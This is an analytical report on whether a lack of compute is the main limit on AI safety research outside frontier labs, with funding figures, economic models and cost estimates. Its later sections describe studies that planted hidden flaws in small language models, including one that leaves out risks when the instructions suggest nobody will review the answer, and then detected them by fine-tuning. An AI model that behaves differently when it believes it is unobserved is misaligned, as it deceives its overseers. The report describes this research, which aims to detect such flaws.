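# Is a shortage of compute what most limits AI safety research outside the frontier labs?

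## What would it mean for compute to be the binding constraint?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look inside them to learn how they reach their answers, and design safeguards for systems that may not do what their developers want. Much of this work happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest is external safety research, which people do at universities, nonprofits and government institutes or on their own.

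Philanthropies pay for much of the safety research outside the frontier labs. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. That includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Several funders often back the same group. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab. One fund in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* makes smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

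Most of these researchers need compute, meaning processing power for research. They rent or own specialised chips called graphics processors (GPUs), or pay to query a model that someone else hosts. They have far less compute than the labs. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on it (Forlini, 2026), while a typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time (cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026).

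Some people think a shortage of compute is the main thing holding back safety research outside the frontier labs, a view this report calls the compute claim. Much safety work now consists of experiments that involve training, altering or repeatedly running large models. A researcher with a good idea and too few chips has to shrink the experiment, drop it or take a job at a lab. A submission to the UK's *Future of compute review* urged the government to expand compute for academics, especially safety researchers, arguing that the groups with access to large-scale compute determine the interests and incentives that shape AI. *Just Compute*, a proposal on an online forum, goes further and sketches a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy cutting-edge chips and share them among academics and nonprofits, so that good researchers could work on socially valuable AI without joining a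 lab.

Funders and hiring managers have more often made the people claim, which is that skilled researchers, mentors to supervise them and projects worth doing run out before chips do. Coefficient Giving, for example, sees "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". If that is right, extra chips will sit idle or run experiments that nobody has thought through. Compute can still be valuable if the people claim is true, and Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to plan larger compute budgets. The two claims conflict only over which input should get the next dollar.

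### What makes a constraint binding

The term "binding constraint", as used here, comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that a government that cannot try every reform should rank the obstacles to growth by the direct gain from easing each one slightly, and start at the top. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that identifying a binding constraint requires comparing a factor with all the others.

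In research, the binding constraint is the input that would raise output most per extra dollar spent on it, while more of the other inputs would add little. The extra output from one more unit or dollar of an input is its marginal value. The comparison is per dollar because the inputs' units differ so much in price. A researcher costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, while a GPU-hour (one graphics processor for one hour, the usual unit for pricing rented compute) costs a few dollars.

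Real cases are less clear-cut than the definition. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a 2018 article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that bottlenecks are a matter of degree and that most fields are somewhat short of many things at once. An organisation can be short of money, a particular skill or both, or it may instead lack something else, such as management time or a workable plan. Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by its own staff's time. This is a limit on grantmaking capacity, the hours that funders have for finding, judging and creating projects, and it doesn't fit neatly under either claim.

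Compute is the binding constraint on outside researchers if more of it would greatly increase what they produce, and would do so by more than easing any other constraint. Arguments about compute often confuse this with two other claims, that these researchers have much less compute than the labs and that they would like more. Neither bears directly on whether compute is the binding constraint.

The compute gap, the ratio between what the labs have and what outsiders have, does not show how much outsiders would gain from more compute. Hausmann and colleagues warn against attacking the biggest distortion merely because it is the biggest. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms have no investments they want to make. They compare Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved little and had poorly schooled workforces. Savings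 were plainly scarce in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30% in 1998 and the country had borrowed abroad to its limit. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they lacked demand at home. Investment there did not rise sharply even when emigrants sent home much more money. Returns to schooling were among the region's highest in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. These differences in returns showed that the two countries needed different remedies, even though their shortfalls were similar.

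A researcher's wish for more compute is also weak evidence that compute is the binding constraint, because free compute is nearly always welcome. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed US AI researchers. When asked which resources it would be useful for the government to provide, 268 respondents chose compute. When asked what they would spend on first if their project's budget doubled, only about a fifth chose compute, and 52% chose hiring. The survey dates from 2022 and covered AI research in general, so it cannot settle what safety researchers need now, but it does show how much the answer depends on whether the question includes a trade-off.

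### An invented example with fixed proportions

Suppose that every safety project needs exactly one researcher-year, at $200,000, and 20,000 GPU-hours, at $50,000. These numbers are invented, and they imply a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Neither input can stand in for the other, so the number of finished projects is whichever of these is smaller:

projects = min(researchers, GPU-hours ÷ 20,000)

Compute is a team's binding constraint if the team could finish more research with more compute but not with more people. Suppose a team of four researchers with 40,000 GPU-hours finishes two projects a year. Another $50,000 of compute would let it finish a third. Hiring a fifth researcher for $200,000 would not add any, because two people on the team are already waiting for chips.

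If the same team had 100,000 GPU-hours, it would finish four projects and have 20,000 hours left over. More compute would not help it finish any more projects, but a fifth researcher could use the leftover hours to finish a fifth. The only change is that the team has more compute per researcher. The people, their skills and the prices are the same, as is the amount of compute at the frontier labs, which is not in the formula.

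The third project costs only $50,000 more, rather than the full $250,000, because the funder has already paid the salary of a researcher who had nothing to run. The same is true of the fourth. At 80,000 GPU-hours all four researchers are busy, so adding only compute or only researchers achieves nothing, and every further project costs the full $250,000. Economists call inputs that are useful only together complements. A finding that compute was binding for a team last year is therefore little guide to what to buy for that team after a large compute grant.

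### When compute can partly replace labour

Few projects are as rigid as that. A team short of chips can have its researchers design cleverer small experiments, and a team short of researchers can run a broad automated search instead of thinking hard about where to look. Inputs that can replace one another are substitutes, and a standard formula for partial substitution is

output = C^a × L^(1−a)

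where C is spending on compute, L is spending on labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the work depends on compute. If a is 0.3, then 10% more compute with the same staff raises output by about 3%.

The best way to split a fixed budget follows in three steps. An extra dollar of compute adds a × output ÷ C. An extra dollar of labour adds (1−a) × output ÷ L. Whenever one of these is larger, the team gains by moving a dollar towards it, so at the best split they are equal:

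a ÷ C = (1−a) ÷ L, which rearranges to C ÷ (C + L) = a

The best share of the budget to spend on compute equals a, whatever the size of the budget. If a is 0.3, the team should spend 30% on compute and 70% on people.

At any other split, an extra dollar of compute yields [a ÷ (1−a)] × [L ÷ C] times as much as an extra dollar of labour. For a team that spends 5% of its budget on compute when a is 0.3, the ratio is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (95 ÷ 5), or about eight. The table gives other cases for the same value of a.

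| Share of budget spent on compute | Yield of a dollar of compute relative to a dollar of labour | Output as a share of the best possible from the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 | 72% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 86% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 97% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 92% |

The eightfold advantage holds only for the first dollar. Raising compute from 5% to 30% of the team's spending would increase its output by about 38%, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold. Near the best split, the exact share hardly matters, and a team spending 20% on compute produces only 3% less than it would at 30%. A funder can therefore avoid serious waste without knowing a precisely, but does need to know whether it is closer to 0.05 or to 0.3. If a is 0.05, the team spending 5% on compute already has the best split, and the compute claim is false for that team. The value of a will differ between kinds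 of safety work, and is presumably close to zero for pen-and-paper theory and much higher for work that trains large models.

Economists use the formula in large part because it is convenient. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) calls it the workhorse for long-run, highly aggregated analysis, and lists among its restrictive assumptions that each input's percentage effect on output never changes. The formula also assumes a middling degree of substitution, and the right degree is disputed even for the frontier labs. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for the formula above, and higher when inputs replace each other more easily. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity from yearly data on AI firms in two ways. With compute measured as a raw quantity, the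 estimate is 2.58, which means research compute and labour replace each other easily. With compute measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, the estimate is −0.10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to fixed proportions, as in the example of the four-person team.

Those estimates rest on simplifying assumptions, including that all labour is of the same quality, and they describe companies building AI. Still, the contrast suggests that a safety team that can learn what it needs from small models can partly substitute ingenuity for chips. A team that must experiment on models near the frontier may have very little room to do this, and its experiments become more expensive with each new generation of larger models. The same reasoning is also a case against unlimited spending on chips, because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*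 (2026) notes, when compute for running models grows much faster than human labour, bottlenecks elsewhere reduce the value of additional compute for research.

### Why a compute shortage is usually a money shortage

Anyone with a credit card can rent GPUs, so a team that spends 5% of its budget on compute and would do better at 30% can, in principle, hire one fewer person and rent more chips. If it doesn't, its leaders may think its current split is right, or its whole budget may be too small. In the second case the team is short of money, and compute is just one of the things it would buy with more.

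Extra labour is harder to buy than extra compute. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more. In fairness it has to raise everyone's pay, so the extra person costs about twice the old salary. Some of the people a field needs may not be available at any salary this year, because they have not yet learned the work. A lack of people can therefore be the main limit on a team with plenty of money. Anyone who claims that such a team is limited mainly by compute has to explain why it hasn't bought more.

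A commenter on *Just Compute* immediately raised this objection, asking why researchers should prefer credits on the nonprofit's own cluster to dollars, which they could spend with any cloud provider or on whatever else they needed more. Replies suggested that chips might be hard to get, that GPU-hours might soon become much more valuable, and that buying chips would leave fewer for the labs. But the original poster conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead. Respondents to Gelles and colleagues' survey had a similar preference for flexibility, with more wanting government grant funding (325) than compute.

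How much compute costs depends heavily on the project. In a 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off*, one commenter doubted that a $10,000 compute bill would make any worthwhile safety project not worth doing, since staff typically cost far more. The original poster had heard of compute spending that could match a high yearly salary within a month or even days. Both can be right. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $200,000 would cover a year's salary or about 110 GPUs running day and night for a month. Many projects need far less compute than that, though for some it would be a modest cluster.

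There are real exceptions, in which a team has the money and still cannot get the compute.

Suppliers sometimes ration chips. If large customers have reserved the available capacity, a small buyer may face a waiting list or a minimum contract that it cannot fill. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the market tightening in roughly this way by the second quarter of 2026. But a tight market makes compute the binding constraint only if buyers have to queue, because if prices rise instead, outside researchers are short of money.

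Lack of model access is a different obstacle from lack of compute. Researchers can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and do what they like with it on rented chips. But a frontier lab decides who may inspect a closed model's internals, fine-tune it or study it before release. More GPU-hours do not provide that permission, so a compute grant would not help a researcher who needs it, even one who describes the problem as a lack of compute.

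Procurement rules can also get in the way. A university may take months to approve a cloud contract, or may steer its staff to a shared cluster where they have to queue to run experiments. Of the academics surveyed by Gelles and colleagues, 46% relied exclusively on computers at their own institution. A forum post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, tried to gauge demand for a university-independent organisation that would manage a cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers. Someone from EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, replied that the group already had plenty of compute and wanted to give it to alignment researchers with little bureaucracy. If offers like that go unused, paperwork may be a constraint, but a shortage of chips is not.

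Finally, some grants exclude compute. A fellowship may pay only a stipend, or a budget may have lines that the researcher cannot change. Such a researcher really is short of compute, and the funder can fix this by changing the terms of the grant, without building a cluster and perhaps without spending more in total.

### What would count as evidence

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives development grants to poorer countries, has turned the economists' idea into a standard procedure. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* sets out four tests for a binding constraint, all of which can also be applied to research.

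The most direct evidence is what teams are willing to pay for. If compute is the binding constraint, teams free to choose between $200,000 of compute and another researcher should choose the compute, and should be willing to cut other spending to get it. If the constraint is people, teams should leave money unspent while jobs stay open, or pay far above the usual salary for someone who can lead a project.

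If compute is the binding constraint, teams given extra compute should finish more or better research than similar teams without it. Comparing them with teams given the same sum in cash would separate the effect of compute from that of money. Unused credits would be evidence against a compute constraint, and so would credits that only replaced compute the team was going to buy anyway, as happened with savings in El Salvador. If people are the binding constraint, new hires should produce good work without a large addition to the compute budget.

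MCC also looks for attempts to work around the constraint. If researchers lack compute, we would expect them to borrow it, test small models when they would rather test large ones, or move to labs for the chips. Moves to labs are hard to interpret, since labs also offer high pay and strong colleagues. If organisations lack people, we would expect them to run training programmes and give research tasks to AI.

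The remaining test is whether research that needs little compute does well outside the labs while compute-heavy research struggles, as we should expect if compute is the binding constraint. But researchers adapt to the compute they have, which makes some of the evidence less reliable. Gelles and colleagues found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, and suggested that people may have chosen fields based on how much compute those fields use. One respondent was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who gave up on large experiments years ago may truthfully report no shortage of compute today, so surveys of current researchers can understate how much compute matters. They can also understate the shortage of people, because they leave out everyone who might have done good safety research but never found a mentor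 or a job.

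## How much less compute do outside researchers have?

A safety researcher at a frontier lab probably has tens to hundreds of times as much compute as one outside. This rough estimate combines a small survey of academics, estimates of how many chips the labs use, and Anthropic's disclosure for a single week. Comparing a whole lab with the whole outside field gives a ratio in the hundreds or thousands, but that is less relevant to whether outsiders need more compute.

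### What academics have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the most detailed count of academic compute. Over three weeks in April 2024, they asked university AI researchers what hardware each could use for a project. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students.

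The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The common chips were the A100, an older data-centre GPU, and cheaper desktop and workstation models. Only 10% of respondents had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute, so they depended on whatever their university owned. Respondents described waits of up to two or three days for a GPU, and longer near deadlines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower.

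Fifty volunteers are weak evidence about academia as a whole, and the survey covered AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. Safety researchers may have more compute if they work at well-funded nonprofits or use the cluster that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety lends out. Access also differs greatly between institutions. One professor's liberal arts college had only four GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. The survey is now more than two years old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, from November 2026, still relies on it.

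Shared public facilities give outside researchers some additional compute. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to compute, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers at the universities that already do the most research used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national facilities between 2014 and 2023.

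Older evidence covers the compute researchers used rather than what they could get. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. In a separate dataset of 650 notable models, academic labs built around 65% of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2024, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, academia's share of notable models of any size had fallen to zero.

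The fivefold difference is much smaller than the ratios below because it compares the hardware used for individual papers, and because "industry" included many ordinary company teams as well as the frontier labs. Compute is also not the only reason academics stopped building the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities seldom employ the engineers needed to run large clusters, and that academics have a wider range of interests, many of which need little compute.

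### What the labs have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best recent estimates of the labs' compute. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its rated speed relative to an H100. The figures below are for December 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
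| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported of the first four. OpenAI disclosed that its chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes a second estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills and gets 1.64 million, almost the same. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware the AI lab gets.

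Much of this compute serves customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving its products and research and development (R&D), leaving about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, which cost about $8 billion for the year. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third went to serving customers.

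Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 R&D compute for research and experiments rather than the final training of new models, and sees the same pattern at other labs. So the labs' compute advantage is largely in the kind of work that outside researchers also do, although the labs' experiments are mostly meant to make models more capable.

### Whole labs against the whole field

The largest ratios come from comparing a whole lab with all external safety research. These sources contain no count of the outside field's chips, but its funding gives a sense of scale. If Coefficient Giving's grantees had spent the entire $351 million it committed in 2025 on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 per chip for a year, they could have rented about 16,000 chips for that year, less than 1% of OpenAI's total. If they had spent a more plausible 10% on compute, they could have rented about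 1,600, and OpenAI alone would have had about 1,100 times as many.

Counting other funders would lower the ratio somewhat. A bigger problem is that the ratio depends on how many people are in the field. If the number of outside researchers tripled and each had as much compute as before, the ratio would fall by two-thirds, but nobody could run a larger experiment. The ratio also includes chips used to answer customers' questions, which no safety researcher would use even inside the lab.

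### Research compute per researcher

Dividing by the number of researchers removes the effect of the field's size. The calculation for OpenAI and a typical academic has four steps.

1. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025.
2. Assume that its research organisation had 2,000 people. This is an assumption, not a disclosed figure. It gives 450 H100-equivalents per person.
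3. A typical academic had four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training one small model, Pythia-1B, would take 18 days on four A100s and 8 days on four H100s. Four A100s are therefore worth 4 × 8 ÷ 18, or about 1.8 H100s.
4. Dividing 450 by 1.8 gives a ratio of 250.

The table shows the smallest and largest ratios that the input ranges allow. The range for R&D compute is half of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total, and the range for staff is again an assumption.

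| Input | Smallest ratio | Central | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute, H100-equivalents | 625,000 | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |
| People in its research organisation (assumed) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| H100-equivalents per lab researcher | 156 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Academic's hardware | 8 A100s | 4 A100s | 4 RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) |
| Academic's H100-equivalents | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
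| Ratio | 43 | 250 | 2,750 |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true ratio is probably well inside this range. The academic figure is 20 months older than the lab figure, but the column with eight A100s also covers the possibility that academics' compute doubled in that time. The central estimate favours the academics by assuming that they keep their GPUs busy all year and by using measured training speeds for the A100. Using rated speeds, as Epoch AI does for the labs, would raise the ratio to about 360.

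Comparing costs gives a similar result. OpenAI's $8 billion comes to $4 million per researcher, assuming the same headcount. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at just under $200,000. Half of such a machine costs about $20,000 a year over five years, which makes the ratio about 200. The nonprofit researcher in the earlier invented example, with $50,000 a year for compute, could keep 2.3 H100s running all year and would also face a ratio of about 200.

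Each OpenAI researcher may not be able to reserve the average of 450 chips, because large training runs take a big share and some teams get far more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports use by individuals, which avoids this problem and the need to guess headcount. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

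An outside researcher paying list prices would need $150,000 a year ($600 a day for 250 working days) to match the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, not including any GPU rental. A $5,000 grant, the smallest offered by the fund described earlier, would last eight working days. The same usage presumably costs OpenAI less than list price.

### Safety researchers inside and outside the labs

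The most relevant comparison is between safety researchers at the labs and those outside, who may want to study the same questions in similar models. The difference in their compute shows what extra experiments outsiders might be able to run, and how much compute they would gain by moving to a lab. A lab's average compute per researcher is a less useful comparison because it includes people who train commercial models.

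Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Six percent of a lab's research compute is a lot by outside standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If at least half of that went to R&D, as in the first half of the year, and if the July week was typical, safety work received about $300 million of compute that quarter. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 averages $250 million a quarter, which has to cover salaries, security and training programmes as well as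 compute. Anthropic's safety compute may therefore cost more than everything the largest outside funder supports in the field.

If Coefficient Giving's grantees spend 10% of that money on compute, Anthropic's safety compute is about 12 times theirs. If they spend 30%, it is about 4 times theirs. The gap per person is larger. Anthropic's $300 million a quarter is $1.2 billion a year, which would be $1.2 million each for 1,000 safety researchers or $6 million each for 200. Those headcounts are also assumptions. These amounts are 24 to 300 times the $20,000 to $50,000 a year used above for an outside researcher.

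Anthropic's 6% may not be typical, because it covers only one week and labs can reassign compute quickly. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the compute this freed. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. The 20% reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because it measures compute used for monitoring, which may protect the public without giving safety researchers any more GPUs.

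It also differs from the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to that much compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more GPUs. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to one source cited by Quartz, OpenAI never settled whether it had promised 20% in each of four years or 5% a year.

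Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute could have become a small share of its total. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a fifth of that fixed amount would have been around 20,000. Two years later, that would have been just over 1% of OpenAI's compute. It would still have been very large by outside standards, about as many chips as Coefficient Giving's entire 2025 commitment could have rented for a year. The episode also shows that moving to a lab does not guarantee a safety researcher enough compute, since safety teams have to compete for it with product teams.

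### Is the gap widening?

The gap between the labs and universities is almost certainly widening. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, growing about 17-fold in total. Unless OpenAI's research staff grew almost as fast, its compute per researcher rose. According to You's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

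There is no matching series for academic compute, but research budgets give a hint of its growth. Median research spending at US computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* In the most recent year, spending at the best-funded departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it hardly changed at the poorer ones. These budgets cover much more than compute, but a department whose compute grew in line with its budget would have fallen far behind the labs.

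Nonprofits that depend on philanthropy may be falling behind more slowly. Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitments are set to grow about sixfold and OpenAI's compute spending about sevenfold, from $6.8 billion to $50 billion. If grantees spent the same share of their grants on compute, the ratio of OpenAI's compute spending to theirs would hardly change, and it could even fall if they moved money from salaries to compute. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, from $2.5 billion in all of 2024 to nearly $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

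Better algorithms do not close the gap if everyone can use them. Suppose a new method lets each chip do three times as much useful work. A lab researcher's 450 chips would do the work of 1,350, and an academic's 1.8 would do the work of 5.4, so the ratio would still be 250. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies with a tenfold difference in compute. It adds that some advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which favours whoever has more chips.

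Outsiders can still gain from such methods in absolute terms. By combining published techniques, Khandelwal and colleagues cut the estimated time to train Pythia-1B on four A100s from 41 days to 18. That makes the experiment feasible for academics who can keep their GPUs for weeks, even though a lab could speed up its own training in the same way. For researchers whose questions a small model can answer, the ratio of a lab's compute to their own matters much less than whether they can run the experiment. Experiments on near-frontier models benefit less, because the compute they need grows with each generation of models.

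Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, gives more help to the side with less compute. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold for companies trying to match the frontier. Safety researchers can save compute more directly by using open-weight models, which someone else has already trained. Training Pythia-6.9B on four A100s would take about 170 days, but a researcher who downloads it can start experimenting at once. Comparing GPUs therefore overstates the disadvantage of outsiders who study finished models, but not of those who need to change how a large model is trained.

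## Which safety projects does a lack of compute stop?

A lack of compute stops fewer kinds of safety project than one might expect, given how much more compute the labs have. When researchers publish how much compute an experiment used, that compute usually costs between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars at current prices. The main exceptions are training runs as large as the labs' own and very large tests of frontier models as agents, in which the models carry out long tasks by themselves using programs and other tools.

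### What compute costs in late 2026

Researchers buy compute by the GPU-hour or by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Companies that host models charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The market prices below come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the list prices come from *AI Cloud pricing* by Nebius, a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of that model, and *TraceBench* (2026), a paper on testing agents, gives the other token prices.

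| Unit | Price |
|---|---|
| H100 for an hour, market price on November 28 | $2.95 |
| H100 for an hour, Nebius list price | $4.50 |
| H100 for an hour, Nebius, if the provider may interrupt the job | from $0.79 |
| H200 (a newer chip) for an hour, market price | $6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, per million tokens | $8 read, $40 written |
| GPT-5.5, per million tokens | $5 read, $30 written |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (open-weight), per million tokens | $0.30 read, $1.20 written |

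For part of 2026, even buyers with enough money could not always get GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that providers had sold out of every type of GPU they offered without a contract. The shortage seems to have eased since. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, although the H100 price reported by EconoTimes had risen 2.1% in the week to November 28.

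### Theory and interpretability

Theoretical work, such as defining what it would mean for a system to accept correction and proving when it would do so, needs almost no compute. Some theorists do pay for AI agents to help them, but that spending is better counted under automated research.

To study a model's internals, interpretability researchers load it into GPU memory, run text through it and record what happens inside, so they first need enough memory to hold the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which examined how narrow training can erode a model's safety, used three versions of a model that size. Comparing all three at once took three A100s, but a researcher with one could load them in turn, losing only time and convenience.

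Experiments on smaller models cost even less. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) ran its experiments on a single workstation GPU and took about two hours to measure the models' internals. Nebius charges $1.80 an hour for a similar card, so those measurements would cost less than $4.

Costs rise steeply for the largest open-weight models, which have about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, such a model fills 13 H100s, so in practice a researcher would rent two eight-GPU machines. The market price for both is about $1,100 a day, or $34,000 a month. The cost is higher for tools that must themselves be trained, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. A researcher limited to four GPUs can't do this work, but a modest cash budget covers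 a few days of it at a time.

### Questioning hosted models

Many safety experiments consist of sending prompts to a model and grading the answers. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) began *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* with a test of this kind. They had planted flaws in five small models. One flaw was to leave out obvious risks whenever the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answer. They tried ten kinds of attack on these five models and five unflawed ones, collecting 100 answers per attack from each model, 10,000 in total.

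Suppose a researcher put 10,000 questions to Claude Fable 5.2, and that each question and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The cost would be

10,000 × (1,000 × $8 + 1,000 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

The same test on MiniMax-M2.7 would cost $15. Anthropic has charged half price on its previous generation of models for requests that can wait, and the same discount would bring the $480 down to $240. Comparing price per token somewhat exaggerates the saving from open-weight models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper by the data firm Ornn, estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

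A smaller test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of never seeing it in that many answers is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Getting 3,000 answers to short questions from Fable 5.2 costs $144. Few teams would drop a project over that, though a student with no budget might.

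### Fine-tuning models to show a flaw

None of the ten attacks could reliably distinguish Kane and colleagues' flawed models from the others, but fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small set of examples) could. Kane's team trained each model on blatant examples of the flaw while updating only a small, random share of its parameters. The models that already had the flaw learned to show it everywhere faster than the others.

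The whole project used about 541 GPU-hours, 469 of them on H100s and 72 on H200s. At the market prices above, the cost is

469 × $2.95 + 72 × $6.88 = $1,384 + $495 = $1,879

The compute would cost about $2,500 at Nebius's list prices, and could cost as little as $430 on interruptible machines. These totals exclude the cost of the hosted model that graded the answers.

Most of this compute goes to repetition. In one experiment, Kane and colleagues compared each of seven flawed models with an unflawed one. They tried seven settings for the share of parameters to update, and repeated each run with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. That makes 7 × 2 × 7 × 5 = 490 training runs, all on a 14-billion-parameter model.

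*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar total of about 1,000 GPU-hours on older chips, which would cost less than $3,000 even at the H100 price. That total excludes preliminary experiments, and most published totals probably understate the actual cost for the same reason. Even if failed experiments multiplied Kane and colleagues' compute costs by five, their compute would cost less than $10,000. If their paper took one researcher-year at $200,000, compute would be about 1% of the project's cost, or about 4% with the failed experiments included.

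The same project would take an academic with four A100s nearly two weeks, based on the training speeds that Khandelwal and colleagues estimated. Many academics can't keep four A100s for that long.

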